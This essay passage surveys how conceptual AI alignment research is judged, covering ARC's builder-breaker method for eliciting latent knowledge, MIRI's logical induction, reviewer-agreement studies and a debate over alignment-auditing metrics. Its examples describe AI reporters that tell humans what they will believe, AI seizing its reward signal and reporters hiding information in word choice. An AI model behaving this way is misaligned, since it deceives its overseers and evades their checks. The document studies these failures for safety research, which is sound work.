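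A cleverer repair uses timing. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, while the human simulator needs the rest of the video, in case people notice something. So the builder penalises reporters that rely on later stages of the predictor's calculation. The breaker responds with a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can now compute what people will believe before it computes what actually happens, so a reporter that avoids the later stages can answer that the diamond is safe.

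Christiano and colleagues avoid having to define "knowledge" by requiring the breaker to describe a case in which the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it has worked out enough to know that the answer is wrong. People with different theories of knowledge can agree that a reporter has failed if it says a stolen diamond is safe. Like Mendel's choice of clear-cut traits, this approach leaves borderline cases for later.

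The method can also expose a bad objection. To challenge one proposal, Christiano imagined an AI system that predicts the world by simulating every atom. He then noticed that the system's computer is also made of atoms, so the system would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. A weaker version of the objection remained, in which the system merely uses concepts that people don't share.

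Builder-breaker is much worse at showing that a proposal works than at showing that it fails. A proposal that nobody can break may be sound, or nobody may have thought of the right case. Christiano expects convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure, but no proof of safety. Those years would be stronger evidence if more people tried and their ideas differed more. Outsiders have joined in at least once, when ARC offered prizes for new proposals. But *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* notes that the published descriptions of the method leave out most of the steps between proposing a solution and finding a counterexample. A newcomer probably has to learn much of the method from worked cases like the diamond, as Kuhn's physicists learned from pendulums.

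### What if the failure never happens?

ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the failures it describes "may or may not come up in practice". Rejecting a method because of one imagined case could therefore rule out a method that would have worked.

Christiano demands a solution that works in the worst case for two main reasons. First, a method that works on AI systems about as capable as people may stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and too little time to invent another. Second, the worst case may be easier to study. A researcher can reject a method after finding one plausible story of how it fails, and can use very simple examples instead of predicting how a messy real system will behave. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%.

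Some of the simple examples are very unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues usually assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of facts in which the probability of each depends on a few others, although no large neural network works so neatly. They argue that a method that fails in a simple system is unlikely to work in a more complex one. This seems right for methods that rely on understanding the system, but it is only a presumption, because a real training process might have some bias towards honest reporters that the simple model leaves out.

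In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski points out that people often mistake the breaker's stories for predictions. For example, alignment researchers claim that training an AI system by reward can't rule out that it will seize control of the reward signal, since a system whose goal is the signal itself behaves just as well in training as one whose goal is what its trainers want. Someone who reads a lot of this research might conclude that the researchers are sure this will happen.

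Demski adds that people can play the game with probabilities, so that the builder argues only that a disaster is unlikely. One of his examples is the "quantiliser", a system that picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a person might take, instead of picking the best one. If a person's actions would cause a disaster one time in a million, a system that picks from the top 1% of them would cause a disaster at most one time in 10,000, because at worst all the disastrous actions are in that top 1%. The guarantee needs few assumptions, and the breaker knows which ones to attack.

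A commenter on Demski's post still thinks the method leads researchers to abandon simple schemes without checking whether they fail. In the commenter's example, developers take a model that has learned from ordinary data and reward it for approaching diamonds. The model may start to value diamonds before it has a detailed picture of its own training, and that early habit may keep it from ever wanting the reward signal. But the breaker can object that this might go wrong, and after several such objections the researchers are working on a strange and complicated scheme. Demski replied that the builder is free to make exactly this argument. The complaint therefore applies more to how people use the method than to its rules.

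Worst-case reasoning seems sensible when searching for a permanent solution, but not when deciding which imperfect method a developer should adopt next year, because the best method available may still fail in some unlikely case.

The game also doesn't determine when to give up on an idea. The AI researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough. Shah recalled early objections to iterated amplification, a proposal in which AI assistants help people evaluate work by breaking it into smaller pieces. For example, it was hard to see how people who each knew only one language could use it to judge a translation. Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. But he also said he could probably always have told a story about how iterated amplification might fail, and that until mid-2017 he thought something like it might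 work without many big changes. He had to judge whether the idea was worth pursuing, which he couldn't do from counterexamples alone.

### Thinking without talking nonsense

Demski finds that the words "agent", "optimisation" and "values" repeatedly cause difficulty when people play builder-breaker on the whole alignment problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, focused mainly on clarifying such words.

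Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, calls this work deconfusion, which roughly means making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor later compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. If every whole number $n$ moves up to $n+8$, the places from 1 to 8 become free, so eight new members can be added without changing the collection's size. Subtracting infinity from infinity therefore has no single answer, because both 0 and 8 would fit. Students can now learn this without Cantor's mathematical ability.

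Soares thinks alignment is full of similar confusions. A program that plays Go seems unlikely to take over the world, however fast its computer is, because it reasons only about a board. So some dangers arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Such reasoning can't require accurate physics, because hunter-gatherers who believed in forest spirits reasoned about the world well. Soares could not say why their picture of a forest counts and a program's picture of a chessboard doesn't.

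Soares compares this work to physics, where Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines. The comparison is imperfect because Faraday's intuitions came from experiments, and other people could test Maxwell's equations with more experiments. Soares admits that, for now, people have to recognise MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments. MIRI had also decided to keep the technical details of its new work private, so outsiders could not judge those arguments either. Under Dellsén's standard, private results do not yet count as progress.

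### A trader who can't get rich

Logical induction is the best example of what deconfusion can produce. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) began with the vague question of how confident someone should be in a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory gives a useless answer, because it requires $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing the calculation, because it follows from basic arithmetic.

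It was unclear what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted a good reasoner to have. For instance, claims it gives a 30% probability should turn out true about 30% of the time, and it should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Earlier work had shown that no reasoner can have all 17, because no method a computer can carry out will both become logically consistent in the long run and grow certain of every true general claim as it sees more examples. People could therefore already learn from the list that their intuitions conflicted.

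Garrabrant and colleagues then treated probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays \$1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the reasoner's current price. Roughly, the reasoner meets their criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The criterion covers only traders whose time to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

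Suppose the reasoner always charges 20 cents for claims that some very late digit of π is a 7, and that these digits come too late for any trader to compute in time. One digit in ten seems to be a 7. A trader can sell one share, wait until someone has computed the digit, and then sell another. With a price of $p$ dollars, the average profit on each sale is

$$p - 0.10 = 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$$

After 1,000 sales the trader has made about \$100, and its profit will keep growing without limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could buy instead and gain about 5 cents a share. The reasoner avoids losing to both strategies only if its price settles at 10 cents. It needs no rule about the digits of π to get there, and the same pressure applies to any other pattern a trader could find and use.

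Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader would not trade.

The researchers designed the algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties: a computer can run it, and it meets the criterion that traders can't exploit it. Ten more followed from that criterion. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about reasoning, for much the same reason that Sturtevant's gene map was convincing when its distances added up. The algorithm lacks three of the other properties, including efficiency, and it's unclear whether it has the last two.

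An important weakness of the criterion is that it rules out unlimited profits but not large ones. A reasoner could charge absurd prices for the first million days and still meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The list of properties tests whether they had understood mathematical uncertainty, but not whether understanding it helps anyone align an AI system. Soares claims only that it gives a clue to how AI systems might use probability in mathematical reasoning.

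In a comment on adamShimi's essay, Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, gave a reason to expect such work to help. When MIRI tried to sketch how to align a powerful AI system, it immediately ran into puzzles about how a system can reason about itself, and it wanted to resolve them. He compared someone confused about decision-making to someone who doesn't know whether a computer could play chess at all, and so is in no position to design a good chess program. His argument makes it plausible that the puzzles matter, but a designer can do without answers to some of them, since people built strong AI systems before anyone agreed on what an agent is.

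### "Oh yeah, they nailed it"

In most deconfusion work, people read a new definition and feel that their confusion has gone, but they have no list of 17 properties to check it against. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give that feeling.

Alex Altair works on agent foundations, the attempt to describe agents and their reasoning mathematically. While planning a history of chaos theory with Elizabeth, he said he doubts that his field will get its first paradigm by predicting data. He expects someone to publish a framework that makes everyone think, "Oh yeah, they nailed it." He thinks this is largely what happened in the 1930s, when Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows simple rules. Mathematicians had been trying to define an "effective method", a calculation that a person could carry out, and they found Turing's answer compelling. Altair's other example is Shannon's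 definition of information.

Elizabeth asked whether reducing confusion is any use if it predicts nothing. Altair thought that clearer ideas often make research faster, but he granted that people can notoriously feel clear while their beliefs make no sense. When she asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion yet, he answered, "Oh, no." Another introduction to the field, *Deconfusion*, also says that the work has not succeeded so far.

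Altair's two examples are stronger than his general claim because each had support beyond a shared feeling of clarity. Several people had proposed definitions of an effective method, and mathematicians later proved that each was either equivalent to Turing's or narrower. This is close to passing Keynes's test of the seventy translators. Shannon's definition came with theorems that engineers could use. The psychologists who borrowed his vocabulary for vague ideas probably felt that their thinking was clearer too, so the feeling alone is weak evidence.

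A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* thinks a paradigm can begin when one idea clears up everyone's confusion at once, as in Turing's time, but expects this to be rare because people think about the world so differently that they seldom find the same explanation satisfying. In the commenter's view, people agree much more easily that someone has made something work, whatever they thought of that person's ideas. The commenter would still let individual researchers choose their work by whether it brings them closer to understanding.

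Mathematics can make the problem worse. adamShimi warns that a formal model looks more serious than the fuzzy intuition behind it, so people may forget to ask whether it captures the intuition. Bensinger had offered Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect as a successful deconfusion, but adamShimi pointed out that Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, later argued that some of Pearl's assumptions were unwarranted. The feeling of clarity is probably best treated as a reason to test a definition on new cases. If people who learned the definition separately give the same answers, that is at least some evidence for it, because they could have disagreed.

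### Should conceptual researchers stay close to current models?

Many researchers would rather get their feedback from experiments. One commenter on *Why I Funded PIBBSS*, a post about an organisation that supports unconventional AI safety research, favours methods that give immediate feedback from current deep learning systems over MIRI's route from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. Another, who had run the organisation's fellowship, thinks even very speculative work gains a great deal from close contact with experiments.

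Experiments could improve builder-breaker. Researchers can train a model by rewarding it for approaching diamonds, then look inside it to see whether it has come to value diamonds or the reward, instead of arguing about which it would value. Demski accepts this as a legitimate move for the builder, but doubts that the results would carry over to much more capable systems. He compares extrapolating from them to judging the land beyond a hill from this side of it.

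The results are also stronger evidence against a proposal than for it. If a reporter trained on easy questions lies about hard ones in a current model, the failure the breaker described has actually happened. If it tells the truth, a larger model with more concepts that people lack could still behave differently. Honest answers from a series of increasingly capable models would still give some reason for optimism that an argument on paper can't provide.

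A third participant replied that most work that founded a new paradigm did involve some contact with evidence, but often in ways that looked nothing like the normal science of the day. The participant found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, the engineer Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon describing their work as dependent on fast feedback from existing systems.

Darwin spent eight years on barnacles and published his theory two decades after he first thought of it. Carnot asked in 1824 how much work a perfect engine could get out of heat, and found that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

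$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

or about 21% for a boiler at 373 kelvin and surroundings at 293. The steam engines of 1824 did far worse than this, so testing them would not have revealed the limit. Shannon wanted to show that good codes exist but did not know how to construct one. He calculated how well a random code would do on average, found that the average was excellent, and concluded that at least one code must be excellent too. Engineers needed decades to find practical codes that came close to his limit.

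These examples support the view that researchers can make progress with slow or unusual feedback, but not that they can do without it. Darwin also bred pigeons, Carnot knew a good deal about real engines, and any competent mathematician could check Shannon's proof. Conceptual arguments about AI agents often can't be checked in comparable ways. All three examples are also successes, so they don't show how often similar approaches fail. The participant who wanted feedback from current models largely agreed about the history, and thought the disagreement was mainly about how strange the founders' methods had looked to their contemporaries.

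Christiano wants theoretical and experimental work to proceed at the same time. ARC can work through many training methods on paper in the time it would take to try one on a computer, and it can consider dangers that current models are too weak to show. But he thinks there may be an even chance that theory will produce no big insight and that only experiments will matter. Even if theory succeeds, he expects the practical work to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work.

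Researchers can test some ideas without a current or future AI model. MIRI's 2018 plans included writing small programs to test its intuitions. ARC now works partly on ways to estimate a neural network's average output from its internal structure, and can check whether these methods do better than running the network on random inputs. One of ARC's older hopes, to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, still has no precise mathematical statement that anyone could try to prove or disprove.

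## How reliable are expert reviews when there is no metric?

Funders and editors who can't test a conceptual idea can still ask experts to judge it. An expert's judgment is more useful if other experts would reach a similar one. There is little data on how much experts agree about conceptual alignment research, but researchers in better-established fields have measured agreement by giving the same work to separate groups of reviewers.

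### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice run an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same submissions. In 2014 its program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, assigned about a tenth of the submissions to both committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they accepted only 22 of the same papers.

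The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and did not tell the reviewers that a second committee was reading the same ones. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees split on 203 of them, or 23%. If each committee had accepted papers at random at the average rate of $p = 0.227$, the expected share of split decisions would have been

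$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 35\%$$

The committees did better than chance, but one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were best. One committee picked 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the other picked 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

When the two committees disagreed on a paper, the organisers later showed the people who had overseen it the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes the committees disagreed because one had found an incorrect proof, or close earlier work, that the other had missed. An extra reviewer can resolve that kind of disagreement, but not one that comes from a difference in taste.

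Machine-learning papers often come with benchmark scores, so these reviewers had more to go on than reviewers of conceptual work do. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the disagreement was taste by splitting the score $y_{ij}$ that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Apart from differences in generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

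Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, lower scores went with fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude proxy, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. But *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern in grant applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often.

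### Grant panels

A grant reviewer judges research that nobody has done yet, which is closer to the position of someone choosing a conceptual agenda. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

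Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but different panels still agreed no more than chance would produce. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides from the same project, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After panels discussed the applications, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

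*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Their task was also unusually hard, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. A larger experiment removed that difficulty by using a set of 48 proposals, half of which NIH had turned down. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three of them, and agreement was still low.

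The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is somewhat more encouraging. It analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, and measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves. Reliability averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 usually considered good. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness, so correcting for harsh reviewers would remove little of it. The researchers had expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists agreed slightly less.

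*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of applications to a European Union scheme, and suggests that the applications' high quality may be part of the reason. This need not contradict the other results. If nearly every application is good and every reviewer gives each one about 90 out of 100, the scores are close together but may not show which application is best.

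Averaging more reviews makes a score more reliable. If a single review has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ independent reviews has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

At the Austrian Science Fund $r$ was 0.26, so nine reviewers would be needed for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75. Many conceptual alignment papers probably don't have nine qualified readers outside the group that wrote them. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* gives a reason to worry about reviewers' accuracy as well as their agreement.

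### Novel ideas and finished work

Reviewers might share a bias against novelty. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested this in 2016 by randomly assigning reviewers to medical research proposals at a university, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own speciality. But in a 2022 study of submissions to 49 journals, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth.

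The two results may differ because journals judge finished work, while funders risk paying for a strange idea that won't work out. Teplitskiy's group also measured novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals, which gives high scores to papers that link established literatures in new ways. We can learn little from this measure about how reviewers treat a paper with hardly any established literature to cite, as is usual in a pre-paradigmatic field.

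Chenglei Si and colleagues tested whether reviewers' opinions of research ideas change once the ideas have been carried out. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For the 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned AI or human idea and wrote it up as a short paper. Other experts then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

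The ideas all concerned language models, and the second set of scores was also expert opinion. Still, the reviewers had evidently seen merit in the AI system's proposals that was no longer apparent after 100 hours of work on them. Conceptual research often has no later stage where someone carries out the idea, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for years.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

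The best-documented outside assessment of conceptual alignment research is from 2016. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, was considering a grant to MIRI and found its work unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them. Four of the five were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that are impractical to check.

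Twelve people reviewed the results. Four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven were computer science professors, and one was a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI programme, spent about another 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the fifth result, an early version of logical induction, because it was confidential and had not been written up.

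The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. Outside reviewers judged whether a paper was sound and original, how hard it would be for someone else to produce, and what it added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers judged whether the problem was a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising the work was compared with other approaches. This was a sensible division, because a logician can check a proof without having any view on AI risk. The reviews of three papers are public in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016):

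| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs | An "important milestone"; about 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | One said "fairly typical", the other "less promising than usual" |
| Inductive coherence, a standard for probabilities of mathematical claims | Neither was much impressed; both doubted its practical use | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
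| Predictions whose outcomes arrive after ever longer delays | Of little significance; one thought an expert would need weeks to match it, the other that a graduate student would need "a day or two" | The same two options |

The reviewers of the third paper disagreed about facts as well as difficulty. One believed that nobody else had studied unlimited delays, but the other listed related papers, noted that a 2013 theorem already covered some such cases, and found errors in the proof of a main lemma. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. His published reply cites a correction by his colleague Jessica Taylor. The reviewers seem to have been most useful on questions with definite answers, such as whether a step in a proof is valid.

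Reviewers of the first paper judged its technical quality separately from its importance. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but that the problem it addressed would probably never matter because real AI systems would not reason by proving theorems.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. Its advisers compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might do in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which looks much more likely now than it did then. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Perhaps he understood the work better than the others, as Open Philanthropy suggested. But people who find a subject promising tend to keep thinking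 about it, so his optimism could also be the reason he had thought about it longest.

### Reviews that MIRI expected

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them, and he published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). For the paper on inductive coherence, he gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 60% "meh" and 20% bad. MIRI also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much more discussion.

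If that was true, the lukewarm reviews told Open Philanthropy very little. How much a review should change someone's mind depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{lukewarm review} \mid \text{real progress})}{P(\text{lukewarm review} \mid \text{no progress})}$$

and when the two probabilities are equal, the review should change nothing. The difficulty is that a group making no progress could say the same thing in advance. MIRI's prediction would have been more useful with an equally definite account of which reviews would have counted against it. Soares did come close in one case, giving a 70% chance that Christiano would regard two of the papers taken together as legitimate progress.

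Most reviewers found the papers on inductive coherence and on delayed outcomes unimpressive, and Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. The first gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the second a way to learn from patterns. The simple methods for doing each were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led within months to logical induction, MIRI's best-known result. One adviser had written that the difficulty of reconciling the two ideas might be more interesting than the paper under review. The review form covered each paper separately, so this observation received little weight.

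Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$500,000. It had considered giving about \$1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it mainly because it had doubts about the research. Most of its reasons for giving anything did not depend on the papers' quality: MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, thought differently from other groups, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review, and the reviewers might be wrong.

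### One very good review

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$3.75 million over three years, mainly because one machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the wider field and at least one of the funder's close advisers considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

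After hearing from its advisers, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it had come to think the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. In judging that chance, a funder can reasonably give one well-informed enthusiast more weight than the average score. An average of 5 out of 10 might come from a dozen reviewers who all find a paper mediocre, or from a dozen split evenly between those who think it could matter enormously and those who see nothing in it. A funder looking for rare successes should prefer the paper that split its reviewers.

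A mediocre paper can find an enthusiastic reviewer by chance. If each of twelve reviewers independently has a 10% chance of loving it, the chance that at least one of them does is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%. Open Philanthropy's three requirements reduced this problem because few people met them. A second reader with the same qualifications, who had not seen the first review, would have reduced it further.

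### Prizes for surviving every known objection

In early 2022 ARC tried a more specific criterion. It offered prizes for ways to train an AI system to report what it knows, the same problem it had worked on with its builder-breaker method. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win \$5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had published. It could win \$50,000 if it was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

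ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, for a total of \$274,000. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the largest award went to Sam Marks, who suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little, as they would if a thief's screen went up just too fast for the camera to catch. ARC replied that the AI system might describe the world in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers could change abruptly too.

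This rule is much easier to apply than "is this important?", but it still required judgement. Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system do some task. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that passes on hidden information through its choice of words. ARC thought such a channel would nearly always exist, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that this counterexample defeated. Proposals that blocked the channel could win a prize, because ARC then had to assume something more pessimistic to defeat them. For another group of entries, the counterexample had the same structure as a published one but was not technically identical, and ARC found it unclear whether it counted as new.

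ARC admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently reflect a proposal's value, since some interesting ideas did not fit the rule. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. This is mild evidence that ARC had covered the obvious options, although the entrants had all read its report first, so their ideas were not fully independent.

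### Written standards

Funders can also make proposals easier to judge by setting the questions. When the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, it published a research agenda sorted largely by discipline, including complexity theory, economic theory and cognitive science. A complexity theorist can then assess a proposal in familiar terms, but whether an answer would make any AI system safer is a separate question, as it was for MIRI's theorem prover. The people who wrote the agenda have to judge that correctly.

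Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a general code of eight principles, including openness, independent verification and explicit accounting for uncertainty. Reviewers score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. The test is also rather harsh on new work, because a paper can seldom cite a replication of itself when it is first published.

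To see whether other people could use the scoring system, Navaie applied it to eight influential papers, and a second person independently scored three of them. The two agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Navaie used a version that gives partial credit for near misses and got 0.79, which people usually call substantial. Three papers are far too few to be confident in it. There is also a discrepancy in the results. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are 0.75 or 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups.

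Even perfect agreement would show only that people interpret the scoring system in the same way. They would also agree if they were just counting each paper's references. Navaie accepts that high-scoring papers may not be better research, and proposes checking later whether their results replicate more often. Both samples also consisted of papers about training methods, attacks on models and the inner workings of networks. Many of the criteria, such as releasing code and data, hardly apply to an argument about what an agent is.

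Another of Navaie's suggestions fits conceptual work better. Funders would set aside 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that offer a credible way to refute a prominent claim. A team could challenge a definition or an argument as easily as an experiment, and a good counterexample would be useful even to reviewers who disagree about the original claim's importance.

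## Should a field without a metric build one?

Alignment researchers would depend less on reviewers if they had a number they all agreed should go up. In August 2025 Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed one for part of the field. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought such numbers would do a young science more harm than good. Over the next year Marks and other researchers built the sort of measure he had proposed and learned a good deal about its faults.

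### Marks's proposal

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complained that in alignment research "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". People who design neural networks try to lower a model's prediction error, and people who make AI systems faster can time them. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure, so newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and a few prominent people decide what matters, although they disagree with one another.

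His proposal covered alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and bad habits in an AI model. Anthropic researchers had recently described AI agents that carry out such audits, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. To test an agent, researchers train a model to have a known flaw and see how often the agent finds it. They can repeat this as often as they like, whereas a human auditor who has learned the answer is no use for a second round. They can then give the agent a new tool and calculate

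$$U = s_{\text{with tool}} - s_{\text{without tool}}$$

where $s$ is the share of audits in which the agent identifies the flaw. Marks proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the agent's success on a standard set of test models.

One of Marks's examples was model diffing, or looking for the differences between two models. Researchers in this area tend to apply a technique to some models and see whether the results look right. He wanted them to ask whether the technique helps an agent discover, for instance, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

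He admitted that the measure was not ready. Only one good test model existed for open-ended audits, and his team had used it both to tune their agents and to score them. He also thought researchers would eventually need tests with naturally occurring flaws, because a tool might work only on planted ones.

### Ngo's objection

Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that great advances bring new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones on a single scale. Predicting which open biological problems the theory of evolution would solve is about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists after Galileo had picked some numbers to improve, they would have had no idea which ones mattered, and Ngo thinks they would have missed most of the progress that followed.

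Ngo also thought that Marks's complaints mostly described a healthy field. In his view, newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing and learning to judge research is the main skill they need. A metric would teach them to optimise someone else's proxy when they should be trying to understand misalignment better than anyone else does. He believed that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. The organisers of an alignment hackathon disagreed in *Making progress bars for Alignment*, writing that even highly flawed targets seem better than none.

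Marks sided with Ngo on this point and said he sometimes sent other researchers irritable messages about badly chosen problems. He was defending one metric, which he had arrived at after much thought about auditing and several technical advances, and said he was not asking people to introduce metrics in general. In his view, a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945. He thought anyone who believed the auditing score would mislead people should explain what was wrong with it.

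Ngo didn't do so in that exchange, so his argument is strongest as a point about timing. Geneticists adopted Sturtevant's map distances only after several years of crossing flies, while Ricardo looked for his measure of value first and never found it. Marks could reply that he had also done the groundwork, though one good test model is not much experience. Ngo's worry about newcomers is harder to answer, because even an excellent auditing score would make auditing more attractive than, say, working out what an agent is, without showing that auditing matters more.

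### Doubts about the test models

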